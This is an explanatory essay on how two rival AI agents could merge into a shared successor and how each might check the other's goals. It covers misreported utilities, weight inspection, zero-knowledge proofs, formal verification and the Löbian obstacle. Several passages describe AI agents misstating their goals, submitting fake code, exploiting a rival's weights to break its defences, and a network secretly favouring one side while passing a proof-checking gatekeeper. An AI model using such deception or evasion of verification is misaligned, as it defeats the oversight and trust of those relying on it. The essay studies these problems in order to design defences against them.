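| 10 telescopes, 5 gardens | 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| 6 telescopes, 10 gardens | 6 | 2 | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| Leave it empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If A is honest, the successor chooses the second plan and A gets 6 telescopes. If A lies, the successor chooses the first plan, and A gets 10 telescopes while B gets 5 gardens instead of 10. A's false report ranges from 0 to 10, as an honest one would, and doesn't look extravagant. B can do the same by claiming that five gardens are almost worthless. If both call their second choice worthless, the two plans tie and the successor can't use the reports to choose between them.

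This problem has no general solution. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, proved in the 1970s, covers rules that pick one of three or more options from the participants' rankings without using chance. If participants can have any ranking, every option can win and nobody can ever gain by lying, then the rule always picks the same participant's favourite.

Börgers and Postl (2009), in *Efficient compromising*, studied a case close to the one facing two parties to a merger. Two agents must choose one of three options, and both know that they rank them in opposite orders. Neither knows how much the other likes the middle option. Suppose each agent values its favourite at 10 and its last choice at 0, and A values the middle option at 4 and B at 7. The middle option is the efficient choice because its total value is 11, compared with 10 for either favourite. But if A claims to value it at only 2,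 the reported total drops to 9. If the successor then tosses a coin between the two favourites, A gets 5 on average instead of 4, and B gets 5 instead of 7. Börgers and Postl proved that in their setting no rule can both get the agents to report truthfully and always make the efficient choice.

Other rules change what the parties report but still leave room for misreporting. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) avoids comparing the parties' scales. It scores a plan for each party by the share of all possible gambles that the party likes no better than that plan, then picks the plan whose lower score is highest. But a party that pretends to despise its second choice also changes its reported ranking of gambles, which lowers that choice's score. Carrasco and Fuchs (2008), in *Dividing and Discarding*, found that, under their conditions, an optimal rule can begin by asking each player only whether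 its preference lies to the left or right of a midpoint. Such coarse questions are harder to exploit, but they also give a successor less information.

A party can also lie about its no-deal payoff. Critch notes that Alice has an incentive to exaggerate how well she would do without Bob, so that he gives her more weight. Each side then risks demanding more than the other can accept, and a merger that would have benefited both may fail.

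Misstated goals are still less dangerous than a sabotaged successor. B can judge the plateau deal by its own values, and if it would get only three gardens without a merger, it gains from the deal even if A lies about its goals. This protects B only as far as B can foresee what the successor will do. A could assign its highest values to a situation that only A expects to arise, and B would have shut down before its loss became apparent.

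### Ways to check

The most direct remedy is to read the goal in the other party's code. This would work well for the AI that Dai described, whose source code contains its utility function, if the AI actually runs that code. It would also expose misreported beliefs if the code stated them. But showing the code reveals other things too, and a trained neural network may have no separate part that states the goal. In online discussion of Dai's idea, one participant suggested isolating the part of each network that evaluates outcomes and training the successor on a weighted average of the two parts' outputs, without translating either into words. A sceptic doubted that the goals could be separated from the rest of the network. Even if they could, B would have to check that the part A handed over was the one that guides A's actions.

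B could instead infer A's goals from what A has done. Critch points to research in which a robot learns what a person wants by watching and interacting with them. Both the robot and the person want the robot to learn the truth, and the person may even act in ways that teach it. A rival, however, has reason to mislead. It might build telescopes only in large groups for a few years before the negotiations, if it would gain more from the deception than it lost by building that way.

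Honest conduct is ambiguous too, because it depends on both beliefs and goals. Suppose an AI declines to pay 2 to try a combination on a safe. It may value the contents at 3 and give its guess a 50% chance, which makes trying worth 1.5. Or it may value the contents at 2 and be 90% sure, which makes trying worth 1.8. An observer sees the same refusal in both cases. Conduct from before anyone thought of merging is better evidence, since the AI had less reason to stage it, but it shows what the AI did with limited resources, not what it would want done with a whole planet.

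Another remedy is to avoid writing the goals down. The successor keeps a frozen copy of each parent, which can answer questions but cannot learn or act, and asks each copy how it values the options. The parties then don't need to foresee every situation or understand their own utility functions. But A's copy has the same reason to exaggerate as A did. Asked about the plateau, it would call the second plan worthless. The successor could hide what is at stake and what the other copy wants, but a capable copy may guess these things or answer every question as though it mattered.

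A frozen copy's knowledge goes out of date, so the successor has to describe the world to it, and the copy's answers may depend on the wording. A successor that searches for highly rated plans may find descriptions that the copy rates highly by mistake. B also has to accept that a working version of its rival will survive inside the machine, and make sure the copy can do nothing except answer.

One method needs no knowledge of anyone's goals. The successor tosses a fair coin and does whatever the winning copy asks. Neither copy gains by lying, because its answer matters only if it wins. In the paperclip and staple case, this method is about as good as any compromise. With the mountain and the valley, the winner would fill both with its own favourite and get 22, and the loser would get nothing, so each party expects 11, the same as without merging. The gain from a merger there comes entirely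 from knowing that A cares about telescopes and B about gardens.

### What counts as a trained agent's values

All these remedies assume that A has a utility function to find. A system that has learned its behaviour from examples may have a collection of habits that no single function fits. It might favour telescopes in one setting and scientific discoveries in another, and state a third goal when asked. Its stated goal, its behaviour and what it would endorse after long reflection could each lead to a different successor. Critch told Filan that real agents also change their beliefs by thinking, without observing anything new, and that his own framework does not handle this well.

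One response is to describe such an agent by a set of utility functions instead of one. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, extended the theorem to agents and groups that cannot rank every pair of options. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) adds a demanding condition. For every way of picking one function from each member's set, the group must have a function that is essentially a weighted sum of those picked. Suppose A's habits fit both a utility function that counts telescopes and one that counts discoveries, while B's fit both one that counts gardens and one that counts plant species. The successor then needs a weighted sum for each of the four combinations. If a plan is better by some of these sums and worse by others, the successor's goal does not determine whether to follow it, and the parties have to add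 a rule that does.

Honest reporting is harder to define when an agent's behavior fits more than one utility function. If A's behavior fits two functions equally well, A can, without lying, report whichever one gets it the better compromise, and B would have no hidden fact to uncover. B could insist that A report every function that fits, but B would then need to know that the list was complete.

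## The risks of showing a rival your code or weights

B could settle many of its doubts about A's goals by reading A's code or running A's weights. But A would have to hand these over while either party could still walk away from the negotiations, and B would keep what it learned if the talks failed.

### What a party gives away

B would learn where A is weak. With a network's weights, an attacker can calculate how the output responds to each small change in the input, and use this to adjust the input step by step until the network fails. An outsider who can only send questions has to look for such inputs largely by trial and error. Security researchers call these white-box and black-box access, and in published experiments white-box attacks are generally stronger. An attacker with the weights can also practise on its own machines, where the owner can't see the attempts. B could ask for A's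 weights to check A's goals, find an input that disables A's defences, and attack instead of merging.

B would also learn the worst terms that A would accept. Suppose again that a sound merger is worth 100 in total and that each party expects 40 without one. If neither knows the other's no-deal payoff, they might settle on 50 each. If B can read in A's code that A will accept anything above 40, B can offer 41 and keep 59. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies when people reveal evidence about themselves. It starts from bargaining of this kind, in which a party that learns the other's situation sets terms that leave the other no better off than walking away. It finds that, in some equilibria, people who have evidence to show are worse off than if they had none. A rival may, for instance, treat a refusal to disclose as bad news.

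Inspection can also expose A's methods. If A has a better way of training networks or designing chips, B can copy it and do better without A. Suppose this raises B's no-deal payoff from 40 to 48. The gain from merging then shrinks from 20 to 12.

Lastly, B would have a working copy of A. B could test many negotiating positions on the copy, then use the most effective one on A. It could also question the copy about A's plans or make it do work for B. B could promise to delete the copy when the talks end, but A would have no easy way to check.

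Even if both parties disclose equally, the weaker one usually loses more. A party with a large arsenal can act on what it learns about its rival's defences, but one with few weapons may not be able to. The party that would do worse without a deal also has more to hide. If B believes that A would get 40 without a deal when A would really get 10, disclosure could cut A's share of a deal from above 40 to 11.

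### Games in which one player can simulate the other

Being open to simulation can also help a party by giving others a reason to trust it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can pay to run an exact simulation of the other before choosing its move. In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and could let an AI from the company Bobble manage it. If the AI is honest, they make $50,000 and split it. But Bobble could instruct the AI to steal all $150,000, so Alice keeps her money in the bank.

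Bobble then shares enough code for Alice to simulate the AI, which costs her $7,000 each time. In the better of the two kinds of equilibrium, Bobble cheats 7% of the time, and Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts the AI blindly. Alice expects to gain $16,250 and Bobble $25,000, instead of nothing. If simulation cost only $1,000, Alice would not simulate more often, but Bobble would cheat only about 1% of the time, because at that rate Alice is again indifferent between checking and trusting. Kovařík and colleagues proved that whenever the only obstacle to cooperation is distrust of the player who can be simulated, cheap simulation makes an equilibrium possible that is better for both players.

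In their other examples, simulation does harm. Two people could start a business together and earn 100 each, with one of them keeping the profits in a password-protected account. Nobody would try to guess the password, because a wrong guess means prison. But if the partner can easily simulate the password's owner, the partner can learn the password and take the money, so the owner refuses to start the business. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player can never benefit from being simulated.

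A party to a merger wants its rival to trust it but has secrets that a simulation would expose. Kovařík and colleagues found games in which the players can gain only if simulation takes some resources, but not too many. Their results assume that the simulation is perfect, that only one side can simulate, and that the simulated agent cannot tell a simulation from the real thing. They warn that a party might supply fake code or change the code afterwards, and that more capable agents may become harder to fool.

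### How much inspection a deal can bear

States that negotiate over weapons have faced the same difficulty for a century. Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) models two states, one of which may arm in secret. The other can respond with war, an arms race, or the offer of a deal that rewards restraint. The first state decides whether to admit inspectors, who make cheating easier to detect but may also reveal where the state is vulnerable.

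A deal therefore needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better by attacking than by keeping the deal. When spying from outside is not enough to detect cheating, a deal is possible only if some level of inspection meets both conditions. If inspection revealed cheating and nothing else of military use, such a level would always exist, and the inspection would never have to be perfect.

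After the Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein did this to protect his life. The security office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded him, and the United States, which was trying to overthrow him, reportedly had agents among the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman say that no evidence supports the more familiar explanation, that he wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown France, which relied on British protection, what a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

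The same trade-off applies to a merger. Suppose B inspects part of A's network, and a sound merger is worth 50 to B and a betrayal 0. The more B sees, the surer it is that the merger would be sound. But B also learns more that it could use against A if it broke off the talks. The numbers below are invented.

| Share of A's network that B inspects | B's confidence that the merger is sound | B's payoff from merging | B's payoff from breaking off, if inspection exposes little | B's payoff from breaking off, if inspection exposes much |
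|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| A quarter | 0.78 | 39 | 40 | 47 |
| Half | 0.90 | 45 | 41 | 55 |
| Three quarters | 0.96 | 48 | 44 | 59 |
| All | 1.00 | 50 | 52 | 62 |

If inspection exposes little, a deal is possible when B sees half or three quarters of the network. With less, B has too many doubts to merge, and with the whole network, it does better by breaking off. If inspection exposes much, B prefers to break off in every row, so A would never let it in. Offering B a larger share would not make a deal possible. A would not open itself to inspection for less than the 40 it expects without a merger, so B could get at most 60 from a sound merger. Even then, with half the network inspected, merging would be worth 54 to B and breaking off 55, and merging falls short in the other rows too.

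Neural networks probably belong nearer the bad end of this range. The same weights produce an agent's goals, skills and flaws, so an inspector cannot easily see one without the others, much as one office in Iraq held two kinds of secret. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make a related point about states in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so closely mixed that monitoring it would intrude on both military and economic secrets.

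Better instruments can make more agreements possible by limiting what inspections reveal. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, neither wanted foreign inspectors in all its missile plants. American negotiators settled for access to one production site and devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving it was banned, without revealing the details of other missiles made there. Coe and Vaynman credit this narrower inspection with helping to make the 1987 treaty possible. A neutral inspector that reports only whether a state is complying could also limit what rivals learn, provided that both sides trust it and neither can infiltrate it. Rival AIs may have no such neutral party, so they would want a method that reveals only the answer to an agreed question.

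### Proof without disclosure

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain the idea with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Alice wants to show Bob that her two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number.

1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets.
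2. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles in them. If the two buckets in each pair match, he can be fairly confident that the tenth pair matches too, although he does not know how many marbles it holds.
3. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair.
4. Bob counts the marbles in both buckets and accepts the claim if the totals are equal.

If each bag holds 30 marbles and each bucket started with 7,412, Bob sees 7,442 twice and cannot tell how many came from the bags. If the bags hold 30 and 25, Alice can cheat only by preparing a pair of buckets that differ by five in the other direction. This works only if Bob leaves that pair uncounted, which has a one in ten chance. If they repeat the procedure, her chance of escaping detection both times is one in a hundred.

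An inspector who verifies that a country is dismantling its nuclear warheads needs to know that the warheads are real, but the country cannot let anyone see how they work. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by Glaser and two colleagues, proposes a way to do this. The researchers note that any proof of a mathematical statement can be turned into a zero-knowledge proof, and they wanted a similar proof for a physical object. Their scheme relies on a reference warhead that the inspector accepts as genuine, perhaps because the inspector picked it from a deployed missile.

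The method resembles an X-ray with neutrons. Detectors behind the warhead record how many neutrons pass through at each point, and the image would reveal the design. So the host secretly loads the detectors beforehand with the negative of that image, giving them higher starting counts where the warhead lets fewer neutrons through. The inspector decides at random which loaded set of detectors goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the warhead under test. If the two warheads are identical and the host has been honest, every detector ends up with about the same total, which is the count it would have recorded with nothing in front of it. The inspector could have predicted this blank image and learns nothing about the design from it.

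A host with a fake warhead could load one set of detectors with the negative of the fake, so that the fake produces a blank image. But the inspector may put that set behind the reference warhead, and then the image will not be blank. Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes under a metal hood. An identical pattern gave a blank image, within the expected noise. The test clearly caught a pattern with left and right swapped, and patterns with one steel cube added or removed. It was less certain when an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, with a 1.3% chance that noise alone would explain the difference, and the researchers suggested repeating the test for differences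 that small. They used simple objects, one angle and one neutron energy, so the experiment is better evidence for the principle than for a working inspection system. The secrecy also holds only if the host follows the protocol, because loading the wrong negative could reveal part of its design. That risk gives the host another reason not to cheat.

Parties to a merger would have trouble finding a reference network to compare against. A warhead inspector starts with one warhead known to be genuine, but nobody has a network known to pursue the compromise goal. The parties could still use comparison for narrower checks, such as whether the network party A runs today is the one it offered for testing last month.

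### Proofs about neural networks

Cryptographers can apply zero-knowledge proofs to the arithmetic inside a neural network, which lets B test A's network without seeing its weights. A first publishes a fingerprint of the weights, a short number calculated from them that no other set of weights would match in practice. B then sends questions, and A returns each answer with a proof that a network with that fingerprint produced it. A therefore cannot switch to a better-behaved network partway through the test.

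Making such a proof still takes far more computing than running the model, because the proof has to cover the whole calculation, and a large language model performs billions of multiplications for each word it writes. Researchers have nonetheless produced proofs for complete runs of language models. If the overhead were a thousandfold, proving a million test answers would take as much computing as answering a billion questions without proofs. Two parties dividing up a planet might accept that overhead for a short test, but it would be much harder to accept for everything a successor does.

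Even if zero-knowledge proofs took less computation, they would have other limits. Such a proof shows that A's network gave certain answers to certain questions, but not how it would answer others or whether A's machines run it outside the test. The answers also reveal information about A, and B could choose its questions to find A's weaknesses or the lowest offer A would accept. B would most like a proof that the network pursues the goal A claims to have. But a zero-knowledge proof can only hide the details of a proof that already exists, and nobody knows how to prove what goal a trained network pursues.

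### Disclosure on conditions

A might be willing to reveal a secret if it could be sure how B would use it. Suppose A's no-deal payoff is either 30 or 45, and B thinks there is an 80% chance that it is 30. B's own no-deal payoff is 40, and a merger is worth 100. If B can make only one final offer, its best choice is to offer A 31. B then gets 69 if A accepts and 40 if A refuses, for an expected payoff of about 63. Offering 46, which A would always accept, would leave B with 54. But if A's no-deal payoff is 45, it will refuse 31, and a merger that would have helped both will fail.

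*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies agents that can make what they do and what they disclose depend on each other's commitments. In the example, A's program could reveal A's true no-deal payoff only to a program committed to splitting the gain from merging equally, and refuse to deal with any other. If A's no-deal payoff is 45, the gain is 15 and A gets 52.5. If it is 30, the gain is 30 and A gets 45. B expects 53.5 if it accepts this condition and 40 if it rejects it. B would rather make its final offer, but A's commitment rules that out.

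DiGiovanni and Clifton proved a general result giving conditions under which agents can, without an outside mediator, reach an outcome that is still Pareto optimal once all the private facts are known. They also showed how to implement this with programs that read each other, in an equilibrium where no player can gain more than a tiny amount by switching programs.

The result assumes that commitments bind and that each agent can see the other's commitments. B's program must actually decide what B does, which is much of what A was trying to verify. The secret also has to stay inside B's program. If B can read the program's memory while it runs, B learns that A's no-deal payoff is 30 and can try to break the commitment.

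### A sealed arena

One participant in an online discussion of cooperation between AIs suggested that each party write a program solely to negotiate on its behalf and submit it to a sealed environment. The programs can read each other there, but only the result comes out, so the parties themselves can remain as opaque as they like. Each party has a reason to submit a program that is easy to understand, because the other program will not make concessions to one whose behaviour it cannot predict.

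A critic answered that a dishonest party would submit a program containing no information about its owner's real goals, use it to extract as many concessions as possible, and later ignore the verdict. The supporter conceded that the arena is useful only if the parties can expect each other to respect the verdict, but considered that a separate problem. Dai's fallback rule partly solves this problem for a merger, because the verdict can be the successor's design. A program that misstates its owner's goals remains a threat, since the arena compares only the programs.

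The verdict can also reveal private information. In the example above, suppose the arena splits the gain equally and announces that B gets 47.5. B knows that its own no-deal payoff is 40, so it can work out that the gain is 15 and A's no-deal payoff is 45. If B can still back out, it can reopen the bargaining with this knowledge.

Repeated use of the arena is riskier than a single use. Even if the arena only announces whether there is a deal, B could submit programs that make different final offers and watch which ones A's program accepts. Six verdicts would be enough to locate A's lowest acceptable offer to within 1 on a scale from 0 to 60. The arena would have to run only once, bind both sides to the result, and use secure hardware that neither side can inspect or alter.

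## What can be proved about a successor before it runs

The parties have no say in the design of each other's existing programs, and they take risks by showing them to each other. They choose the successor's design together, so they could insist on one that comes with a mathematical proof that it will keep their agreement. A proof can cover every case, while tests cover only those that somebody tried. Party A can also accept a formal proof that party B wrote without trusting B, because a short program can check that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule.

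### One program instead of all programs

Rice's theorem seems to rule out proving how a successor will behave before it runs. In the early 1950s the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given property of behaviour, if some programs have the property and others lack it. A property of behaviour depends on what a program does, not on how it is written.

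No program can always tell whether another program will ever order the demolition of a telescope. Suppose such a checker existed. For any program P that has nothing to do with telescopes, we could write a program Q that runs P and orders a demolition if P finishes. The checker could then tell whether P ever finishes by inspecting Q, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every P.

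If B hands A an arbitrary program, A has no method guaranteed to determine whether it is safe. But the parties to a merger need to establish this for only one program, their successor. They can write the successor and its proof together, and reject any design whose proof is missing or faulty. They will also reject some sound designs because nobody has found a proof for them, and one of those might have been more capable.

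Programmers have worked this way on a small scale. In 2009 an Australian team completed a proof that the seL4 kernel behaves as its specification requires. A kernel is the core program of an operating system and controls how other programs use the memory and the processor. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of code, and its proof had about 200,000. Dai's fallback rule for incomplete transfers would probably be shorter than the kernel.

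### From the program to the world

Suppose the parties prove that the successor follows the fallback rule. The program represents a transfer as an entry in a register, and the proof covers only the register. If B registers land that it doesn't own, the successor follows the rule exactly and A still loses.

The parties might also want to prove that the mountain will end up with 20 telescopes. Since the program only sends orders, they need a mathematical description of how orders turn into telescopes, including the building machines, the weather and anyone who might interfere. They can then prove only that the orders lead to 20 telescopes in the world as described. If B knows that the mountain has unstable ground and leaves this out of the description, the proof will still be valid, but the telescopes will fall down. A therefore has to verify B's contributions to the description as well as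 B's claims about its goals.

### The Löbian obstacle

A capable successor will probably rewrite parts of itself and build further machines. The parties will have shut down by then, so they would like a guarantee that covers these later machines too. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, models agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn. *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, describes the wider aim as making an agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable even when those versions are far more intelligent. Both papers came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

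The difficulty arises as follows:

1. An agent M reasons in a formal theory T, which is a set of axioms and rules of inference. It takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action will keep the agreement.
2. M considers building M′, which will follow the same rule and reason in the same theory.
3. M can prove that if M′ takes an action, T contains a proof that this action keeps the agreement.
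4. To approve M′, M has to get from "T proves that the action keeps the agreement" to "the action keeps the agreement".
5. It therefore needs the principle "if T proves X, then X is true". By Löb's theorem, on which the cooperation between two FairBots also depends, T can prove this principle for a statement X only if it can already prove X.

So M can approve M′ only if it first proves, for every action M′ might take, that the action would keep the agreement. M would have to do all of M′'s thinking in advance, which defeats the purpose of building something more capable. A simple case shows why T needs this restriction. Let X be "0 = 1". If T could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it could also prove that 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless.

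Weaver (2013) pointed out in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* that even if M knows that M′ reasons correctly in T, it can't act on a report that M′ has proved something. M has to get the proof and check it line by line. M has the same problem with its own reasoning. It may have a short proof that a proof of X exists, but it can't act on X without the proof of X itself, which may be astronomically long.

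### Ways round it

The simplest remedy is to have M′ reason in T and give M a stronger theory, T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true. M can then approve M′, but M′ can approve only an agent that reasons in a theory weaker than T, and each later successor needs a weaker theory still. LaVictoire and colleagues use a similar ladder of theories, in which each adds the axiom that the one below it is consistent. If the parties start the successor on the thousandth rung, it can replace itself a thousand times. This may be enough, since ordinary engineering proofs rarely need a strong theory. But the number of replacements is still limited for a reason unrelated to the agreement, and a machine on the bottom rung cannot approve a successor that uses the same theory.

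In another version of this remedy, M proves that M′ is safe whatever the number of rungs. Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar took steps towards this in 2015 with a proof assistant, a program that helps people write and check formal proofs. They had to assume that certain extremely large infinite sets exist, which cannot be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics.

Weaver suggested loosening the rule for acting so that M could act once it knows that X is provable, without having a proof of X. M could then rely on a correct report from another machine. But if M′ also uses the looser rule, M learns only that T proves that T proves X, which is again one step short of what M's own rule requires. Weaver later constructed systems that in effect verify their own soundness, but using a notion of "assertible" statements that is weaker than truth.

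A logic of belief can also escape Löb's theorem by changing what a reasoner may infer about its own beliefs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists three conditions that lead to the theorem when an agent can form sentences about itself: the agent believes Q if it believes both P and "P implies Q", it believes that it holds each of its beliefs, and it believes everything it can prove. Most models of agents in game theory and computer science include these conditions, and the paper shows that several standard models become inconsistent when the agent also trusts its own beliefs. It proposes two logics that avoid this. However, a logic that keeps self-reference and escapes the theorem has to weaken at least one of the three conditions, and all three are useful to an agent reasoning about a successor.

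Löb's theorem does not carry over to reasoning with probabilities, as Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport built on this in *Understanding Trust* (2025), asking when an agent would see no advantage in modifying itself. Their agents maximize expected utility under Dai's updateless decision theory, which picks the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned its situation. In the simplest case, the agent chooses a single plan covering every situation, and its payoff depends only on how it behaves. So for any plan that involves self-modification, another plan produces the same behaviour without it, and modification never does better. But this agent settles everything in one enormous calculation and never has to trust a later version of itself.

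A more realistic agent decides situation by situation, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It wins $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red, although it would win more by rewriting itself to press green. Demski and colleagues had to assume that such cases don't arise. In their most developed result, the agent knows what rule its later self will follow but not what that self will do, as the problem requires. But each self-modification can change only one future choice, and the agent must know how good its best later choice will be before it knows what that choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and they describe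 their results as mathematical sketches.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explores estimates that rest on arguments weaker than proofs. With such estimates, an argument that a good argument for X exists might count as a reason to believe X, and Löb's theorem does not seem to prevent this. Later arguments can overturn such an estimate, but not a valid proof.

Probabilistic trust also declines over many generations. If the successor replaces itself repeatedly and each replacement independently has a 0.999 probability of being sound, the probability that all are sound falls to 0.8 after about 220 replacements and to 0.37 after a thousand. A party that needs a confidence of 0.8 would have to limit the number of replacements or demand much more certainty about each one. The parties can still prove things about the first successor despite the Löbian obstacle, because they can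 reason in a stronger theory than it does.

### Checking a network for every input

Most of this work treats agents as programs that reason in a formal theory. A neural network, by contrast, does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input, so Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from checking a single pass through it. Running the network on every possible input would work in principle but is infeasible even for small pictures. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each can take 256 values there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible pictures. Rice's theorem applies again if the network can write and run programs with unlimited memory.

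In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues showed that there is probably no method that always verifies a neural network quickly. They studied networks whose units apply the ReLU rule, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. They proved that deciding whether any input within given limits leads to an output within given limits is NP-complete. A proposed answer to such a problem can be checked quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists think none exists. With each unit fixed as either on or off, the network becomes a simple linear formula, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off. The team's tool, Reluplex, could rule out most combinations without examining them. It verified properties of networks of about this size, which the researchers had trained to advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions.

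Many current tools calculate a range of possible values for each unit, layer by layer, and split the problem into cases when the ranges are too wide. Suppose a network takes a number x between −1 and 1. One unit computes ReLU(x), another computes ReLU(−x), and the output is their sum. Each unit's value lies between 0 and 1, so adding the ranges gives an upper bound of 2, which is too weak to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Treating x ≥ 0 and x < 0 as separate cases proves it, because one of the units is 0 in each case and the output is at most 1. Large networks can require an enormous number of such cases.

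Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that eleven teams entered this year, up from eight in the contest that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 contest set 3,618 problems on 553 networks, including these:

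| What the network does | Weights | Numbers in each input |
|---|---|---|
| Stabilizes a control system | 275 | 6 |
| Classifies sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| Advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| Recognizes objects in small pictures | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Generates images from a camera on a car | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| Recognizes objects in photographs | 138 million | 150,000 |

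The organizers set these network sizes, and a tool scores nothing on a problem if it runs out of time. The image generator has millions of weights but only five inputs, so a verifier has a much smaller range of inputs to check. In image recognition problems, the tool usually has to determine whether the network still gives the right label when every pixel changes slightly. A proof for one picture covers only the pictures very close to it, so proofs for 200 pictures guarantee nothing about a picture that isn't close to any of them.

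Large language models are harder to verify because they have billions of weights and conversations are much longer and more varied than these inputs. Another obstacle is that the competition's properties are formulas about input and output numbers, and nobody has a formula for "this network pursues the compromise goal". Until someone writes one, more computing power would not help a verifier check that property.

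The tools can also be wrong. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. One entrant, SobolBox, reports that a property holds if it has searched for violations and found none, and its developer acknowledges that this is not a proof. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers at every step, so a network could satisfy a property in exact arithmetic and violate it on a chip. Ladner and colleagues tightened their rules for such borderline cases this year but could not remove the problem. PyRAT, which came third, can allow for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Parties to a merger would need that, because a rival could search for weights that satisfy the property only in exact arithmetic.

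AI may make such tools easier to build. Two researchers built Vibecheck, which came second, in two months by having Claude Code, an AI coding tool, write it. This speeds up the programming, but the problem these tools solve remains NP-complete.

### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

A verifier can do better if somebody has worked out how a network does its task. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, which they had trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. The simplest way to prove that such a network is accurate is to run it on every input, which takes about 17 million runs for four numbers from 0 to 63. If the network works by attending to the largest number and copying it, a shorter proof can show that this mechanism works and put an upper bound on how much the rest of the network can interfere.

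Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more accurate understanding gave stronger guarantees. But small irregularities in the weights, which fitted no explanation, added up and weakened the guarantees considerably. Wilson Wu and colleagues later applied the method to networks that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group. Their explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained, and checking the guarantee was about three times as fast as running every input. These are proofs about trained networks, but the tasks have exact right answers and inputs that researchers can list in full, and dividing a planet between telescopes and gardens has neither.

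### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a research programme for AI with quantitative safety guarantees. Such a system would need a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof could show that the chance of harm is below some figure instead of ruling harm out.

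The programme is attractive for a merger because the parties might not have to prove anything about a large network. They could build a small gatekeeper program that blocks any order from the network unless it comes with a proof that the order stays within agreed limits. The gatekeeper would be ordinary code, perhaps no longer than seL4, and the parties could verify it today even if the network remained opaque.

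This works better for preventing harm than for pursuing a goal, because a successor that did nothing would never break a limit. If the network secretly favoured gardens, it could propose the orders that helped gardens most and still stay within the limits. The parties could tighten the limits until little room for favouritism remained, but they would then have to decide in advance almost everything the successor would do, and would gain little from its intelligence.

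Critics of the programme focus on the world model. In a 2024 essay on LessWrong, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world, and that nobody could collect the data needed to predict, for example, everything a new molecule would do in a human body. Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact. Engineers certify aircraft with simplified models and generous safety margins, and AI systems could help write better models and longer proofs.

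This reply is reasonable for narrow promises, such as keeping machines out of a marked area. It is weaker for a successor with wide powers, because a capable network looking for an order that passes the gatekeeper might find errors in the model, whereas the weather does not search for errors in an aircraft designer's model. The proof also cannot make a party more confident in the result than it is in the model. Suppose the proof shows that the risk is one in a million if the model is right, and A is 90% sure that the model is good enough. A cannot count on being more than about 90% sure of the result. If A must be 80% sure to merge, this doubt alone takes up half of the 20% it can accept.

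### What the parties could prove today

With present methods, the parties could prove some claims about a successor but not those that matter most to them:

| Claim about the successor | Could they prove it today? | What would remain in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| It follows the transfer and fallback rules | Yes, if the rules are ordinary code of modest size | Whether the register is true |
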